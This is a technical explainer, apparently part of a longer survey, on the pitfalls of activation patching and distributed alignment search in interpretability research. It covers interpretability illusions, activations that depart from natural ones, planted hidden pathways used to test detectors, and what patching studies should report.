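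Goodfire also stops short of the strongest reading of its results, accepting in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that straight steering succeeds when a concept lies on a straight line. Fel, who also works there, co-wrote the study of the largest number so far, which limits the company's case by showing that a model can use one straight part of a curved code. The unequal replacement of activations would be a problem no matter who had run the experiment, and an outside group could resolve it with the same public model.

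## When an intervention gives the right answer by the wrong route

Patching and steering show how a network normally works only if its later layers process an edited activation the same way they process one the network computed itself. But an edit may create an activation that no real text would produce, and this may trigger a computation in the later layers that never otherwise occurs. The model can then give the answer that a hypothesis predicts even though the hypothesis is false.

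### Searching for a direction to patch

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it. To test a narrower claim, such as that one direction records which of two names came first, researchers have to patch only that direction, but they usually don't know which direction it is. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds it by training.

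GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". Perhaps it works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then uses this to choose the other name. To test this with DAS, researchers pair the sentence with one that begins "When John and Mary". If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two sentences at the same layer and token, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch is

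$$\hat h = h_A + (v\cdot h_B - v\cdot h_A)\,v.$$

The patch copies the other sentence's value along $v$ and keeps everything perpendicular to $v$. If $v$ records the order of the names, the model should now answer "John". Gradient descent adjusts $v$ over many such pairs to make the expected answers more likely, without changing the model's weights. If the hypothesis needs several directions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Boundless DAS, a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many to swap.

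The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model's answer matches the prediction. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the proposed algorithm. But even a perfect score may not show what a code represents. In one of the first two experiments with DAS, a code seemed to represent whether one word entails another, but it turned out to consist of separate codes for the two words.

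A more serious problem is that the training depends only on the output, so it can select any direction that makes the model give the predicted answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

### One direction from two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. For input $x$, the hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

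Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction midway between the first two units, $v = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds 2 to each of these units:

$$(1, 0, 1) \to (3, 2, 1), \qquad 2\times 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The output is 5, as it would be if $v$ normally carried the input. But the first unit supplied only the difference between the inputs and the second only the effect on the output, and nothing links the two when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

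Feed-forward layers leave plenty of room for it. In the smallest GPT-2, each one has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the Mary and John task in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributed little to the answer. They also ran it in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

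| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Feed-forward layer, DAS direction | 47% | 4% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 124% | 55% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 141% | 75% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect later layers, and patching all the neurons did not help. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect three attention heads known to retrieve the name. Most of the effect remained. They recommend searching in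 the residual stream because everything the model has computed at a token passes through it, so nothing can bypass the patch.

### How much the illusion matters

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom invented DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. The third unit in the small network does carry the input, but when they removed the disconnected part of its direction, the patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

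The calculation is misleading because removing the disconnected part also shortens the direction, so the patch moves the activation only part of the way. Restoring the direction to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because this network has a single output and any patch along the one direction that affects it must copy the output exactly. This test therefore can't separate faithful from illusory directions here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

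Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. They regard a direction that changes 4% of answers as a failed search, since DAS reached about 85% in their own work on the language model Alpaca, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. In practice the two groups' views are close. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found in the residual stream changed 70% of answers and the one in the feed-forward layer changed 4%, so anyone who required a high score would have rejected the illusory direction.

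They criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues patched GPT-2 XL to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Each search used a single pair of facts for both training and testing, and many directions could fit one pair. The criticism is fair when the experiment is used as evidence about DAS, which should be trained on many examples and tested on others.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a real part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of their small network would turn the illusory direction into the faithful one. They call the direction in GPT-2 illusory because they treat a feed-forward layer as a natural unit. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two parts of a model that exchange information. Patching whole activations, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, avoids this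 problem because it doesn't involve searching for a direction.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Patched activations commonly differ from natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.414 from its centre. The paper proves that enough patches of this kind will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

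They then tested three methods on language models. The first adds average differences, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding vectors, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third is Boundless DAS. In all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from one another. This doesn't refute the earlier results, because such a difference is harmless if it lies only along directions that the later layers discard. It can also be harmless in other cases, such as when the later layers depend only on a coordinate's sign.

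A departure from natural activations is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues describe a network that chooses class A when the sum of three units is positive. The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for B. The third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero for all four.

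Adding the average difference between A and B to the first B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now chooses A, as intended, but the other two units stay at zero and the whole score comes from the third. With the second B activation, the same patch also makes the network choose A, but through a unit that A normally uses. So the same method can give valid evidence on one input and misleading evidence on another.

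A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of this example, the patched network chooses A until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. Without the patch, the network would never choose that class when the signal is below 1.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation $\hat h$ towards $h_{\text{CL}}$, the average of natural activations with the content that the patch should produce:

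$$\tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty restricted to the patched directions also helped the learned directions work on unfamiliar classes. The penalty shrinks both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, so it lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not rule one out.

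### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows the true route in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't easily check whether a test for wrong routes works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later feed-forward layer, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly higher than $u\cdot x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent unless an intervention pushes $x$ beyond its natural range.

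In the gender task, the model continues sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. They counted a successful intervention as a wrong-route success if switching off the planted units reversed its answer.

The obvious warning sign is an edited activation far from any natural one. Two measures capture this: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. Each measure's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong-route success a larger distance than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

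On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than guessing. Wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted units let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the decision, while the model's own route often needs a larger change. On the agreement task, neither distance scored above 0.62.

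Their own test looks at later layers instead. It reruns the intervention but keeps each later feed-forward neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer. If $m$ is the model's preference for its answer and $m_{\text{range}}$ is the preference that remains under this restriction, the score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ m - m_{\text{range}})}{\text{typical preference on natural prompts}}.$$

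For example, if the preference falls from 3 to −1 and the typical preference is 4, the score is 1.

When the pathway pushed single neurons outside their natural ranges, this test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. Liu and Chen treat that as a sanity check, because restricting the neurons comes close to switching the planted pathway off. In the harder version, the pathway worked through 128 existing neurons, each of which stayed within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. For this case they also tried replacing each later layer's activity with its closest match on a surface fitted to nearby natural activity before applying the range limits:

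| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance | Range test | Range test after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
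| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21 when Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on another graphics card.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. These results show that DAS can reach high interchange accuracy by an entirely wrong route. They don't estimate how often it misleads researchers in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen chose how strongly the planted pathways affect the answer.

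Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model in which it was tried. On the gender task, the share of successes that depended on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help much when DAS was barred from using the directions that carry the model's own signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

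### Signs of hidden pathways in ordinary models

Liu and Chen also applied the range test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1, meaning that activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical preference. Among successes from standard interventions, including DAS and patches of whole activations, at most 0.8% were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

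The exception was a search in Qwen that barred DAS from the model's ordinary DAS direction and from the one or four directions in which its activations varied most. On the agreement task, about 30% of the few successes were suspect (49 of 154 in one version and 47 of 155 in the other). All the suspect successes came from patches at the last token and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. The same kind of search in Pythia-6.9B, with only the single most variable direction excluded, produced 2,232 successes, none of them suspect.

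The low rates are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes at the same threshold when single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unnatural. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. The suspect cases in Qwen are uncertain too, because later layers may compensate when the test restricts earlier ones.

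### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for directions, so it assumes a linear map between the activation and the variables in the hypothesis. Some codes may not fit that assumption, and a more flexible map could capture them. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, without a limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak conditions. In its experiments, non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random, untrained weights.

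This happens because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The network then contributes little more than distinct activations and the ability to produce every possible output.

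Requiring the map to be linear makes a high score much more meaningful, because a rotation can rearrange information but can't carry out most calculations. Linear maps can still handle many curved codes. The weekday circle, for example, lies mostly in a plane, and DAS can swap the whole plane. But the search may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Linearity also isn't enough by itself, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a layer with random weights. A high score is better evidence if the map uses few directions, works on new inputs and does much worse on an untrained network.

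### Comparing an edit with natural variation

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) checked whether their interventions had pushed activations outside the natural range. They asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in answers it had given. Their experiments suggest that the model stores its confidence at the line break after the answer and retrieves it when giving the rating.

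The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and between 91% and 110% of their length. For 90% of natural pairs, the cosine was between 0.997 and 1 and the ratio of lengths was between 0.90 and 1.11. The edited lengths are therefore within the natural range. The directions may not be, because a cosine of 0.991 would meet the reported bound but be unusually low for a natural pair. Natural activations are also so similar here that a meaningful change in confidence might barely change the cosine.

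Their other controls are more convincing. After they disrupted the model's access to its answer, a patch at the line break restored 24.3% of the lost confidence, while the same patch one token later restored none. The activations were about equally far from normal at both tokens, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

They also replaced the activation at the line break with one from another question. When the other question had a different confidence rating, the model's rating moved towards it, and changed more than when the two questions had similar ratings. Both kinds of swap insert an activation from an unrelated question, so disruption alone is unlikely to cause the shift.

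### What a patching study should report

Whether an unnatural route matters depends on the claim. If researchers say only that a direction can control the output, the route may not matter, but it does if they say that the model normally uses that direction. For the second kind of claim, a study should report:

- the layer and tokens where the researchers patched, along with the effect of patching the whole component and of removing any part of the direction that later layers ignore;
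- the share of answers that changed as predicted on examples not used in the search, as well as any change in the model's preferences;
- the kind of map and number of directions they allowed, and how well the same search does on a network with random weights;
- the distance between edited and natural activations, compared with the distance between natural ones;
- the effect of an equally large edit at a neighbouring token, and of a swap that should leave the answer unchanged;
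- how much of the effect remains when later layers stay within their natural range, and whether that test can detect a pathway planted in the same model;
- the results in contexts that differ from those used in the search, because a hidden pathway may affect the output only there.
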